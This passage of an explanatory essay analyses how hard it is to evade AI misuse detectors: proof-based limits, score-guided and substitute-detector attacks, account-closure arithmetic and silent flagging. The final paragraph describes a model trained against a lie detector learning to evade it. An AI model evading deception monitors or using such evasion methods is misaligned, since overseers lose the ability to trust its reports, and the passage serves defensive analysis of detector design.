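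This incompleteness result shows that a checker cannot prove some truths about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without proving anything about program length. Vassilev also takes the prompts in the proof from the set that the policy already blocks, so the proof does not produce a harmful prompt that gets through the filter.

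The broad conclusion is also false as stated, because the single rule "block every prompt" stops all attacks. It would at least have to require that the filter let harmless prompts through. Even then, a real system limits prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a complete list of the harmful ones would be a finite set of rules. Nobody could compile that list, but only because it would be too long.

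A related result does limit filters that judge computer programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no filter can pass every program that would never delete a user's files and block every one that would. A filter can still block any program it cannot assess, but it will then block some safe programs too.

Neither result shows how often a filter fails or how hard it is to make one fail. The unprovable statements could all concern prompts that nobody would send. Vassilev says the proof doesn't show attackers how to break a filter, and recommends searching for new attacks and updating the rules as they are found. In the news release, Vassilev says the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the proof.

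### How hard it is to find an evasion

How easy a detector is to evade depends on whether an unflagged harmful input exists and how hard it is to find. Ball and colleagues' attacker can produce such inputs with little computation, but only for a specially designed model. In other cases, the difficulty depends on what the attacker can see, how many attempts they can make and whether anyone notices those attempts.

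An attacker with a copy of the detector can test unlimited edits in private. If they can also see its score, they can keep only the edits that lower it. Bhatt and colleagues calculate that if each step lowers the score by at least 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack needs at most 100 steps, however many ways there are to vary the prompt. This assumes that the attacker can always find an improvement, which is often the difficult part.

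An attacker who sees only whether a request went through learns much less. In the earlier example, there were about 10³³ ways to make five substitutions in a 200-token prompt. If only one of them worked, and each attempt could rule out half of those remaining, about 110 attempts would be enough to find it. But a blocked attempt usually rules out only itself, so the search could take up to 10³³ attempts. Real attackers need a number of attempts between these extremes, because their knowledge of language and similar detectors lets them rule out many options at once.

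Attackers can also practise on a substitute detector. If the substitute has the same threshold as the real detector, and their scores never differ by more than some margin, then an input that scores below the threshold by more than that margin on the substitute will also pass the real detector. Bhatt and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for attacks on models. An attacker with such a substitute needs no practice attempts on the real system, so keeping a detector secret offers little protection if someone can build a close copy.

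Limits on attempts matter most when failures have consequences. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, and that each failure leads the developer to close the attacker's account with probability c. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is

q / (q + (1 − q)c)

The table shows the results for an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

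| Chance that a failure closes the account | Chance of success per account | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 9% | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 101 |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. An attacker who can open accounts freely may not mind needing 101 of them, so checks on identity or payment can make evasion harder without changing the detector.

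Developers can't close an account after every flag, because most flags on rare behaviour are false. Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.1% of exchanges, only about one harmless user in 6,700 would get three or more flags in 100 exchanges. Someone whose attempts set off the detector half the time would reach three flags after six attempts on average. But false alarms are not independent. A security professional who asks many harmless questions that resemble attacks would collect flags much faster than other users.

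A developer can also withhold feedback by flagging an exchange without interrupting it. The attacker then can't tell whether an evasion worked and has nothing to guide the next attempt. But the harmful reply has already gone out, so this approach is better suited to harms that build up over many exchanges than to those a single reply can cause.

Once someone finds a way to evade a detector, other people can use it without repeating the search. In the NIST news release, Vassilev warns that after hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. An update to the detector may stop the method from working, so the method's usefulness to attackers depends partly on how quickly the developer learns of it.

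For deception probes, the search for a way to evade the detector may happen without a human attacker, since training a model with a lie detector can teach the model to evade it. Training can involve a huge number of small steps, and a failed step does not get an account closed, as a human attacker's failed attempt might. Developers can prevent this search by keeping the detector out of training and using it only for testing and monitoring. They may still search for evasion by accident if they repeatedly change the training method and keep whichever version sets off the fewest alarms.
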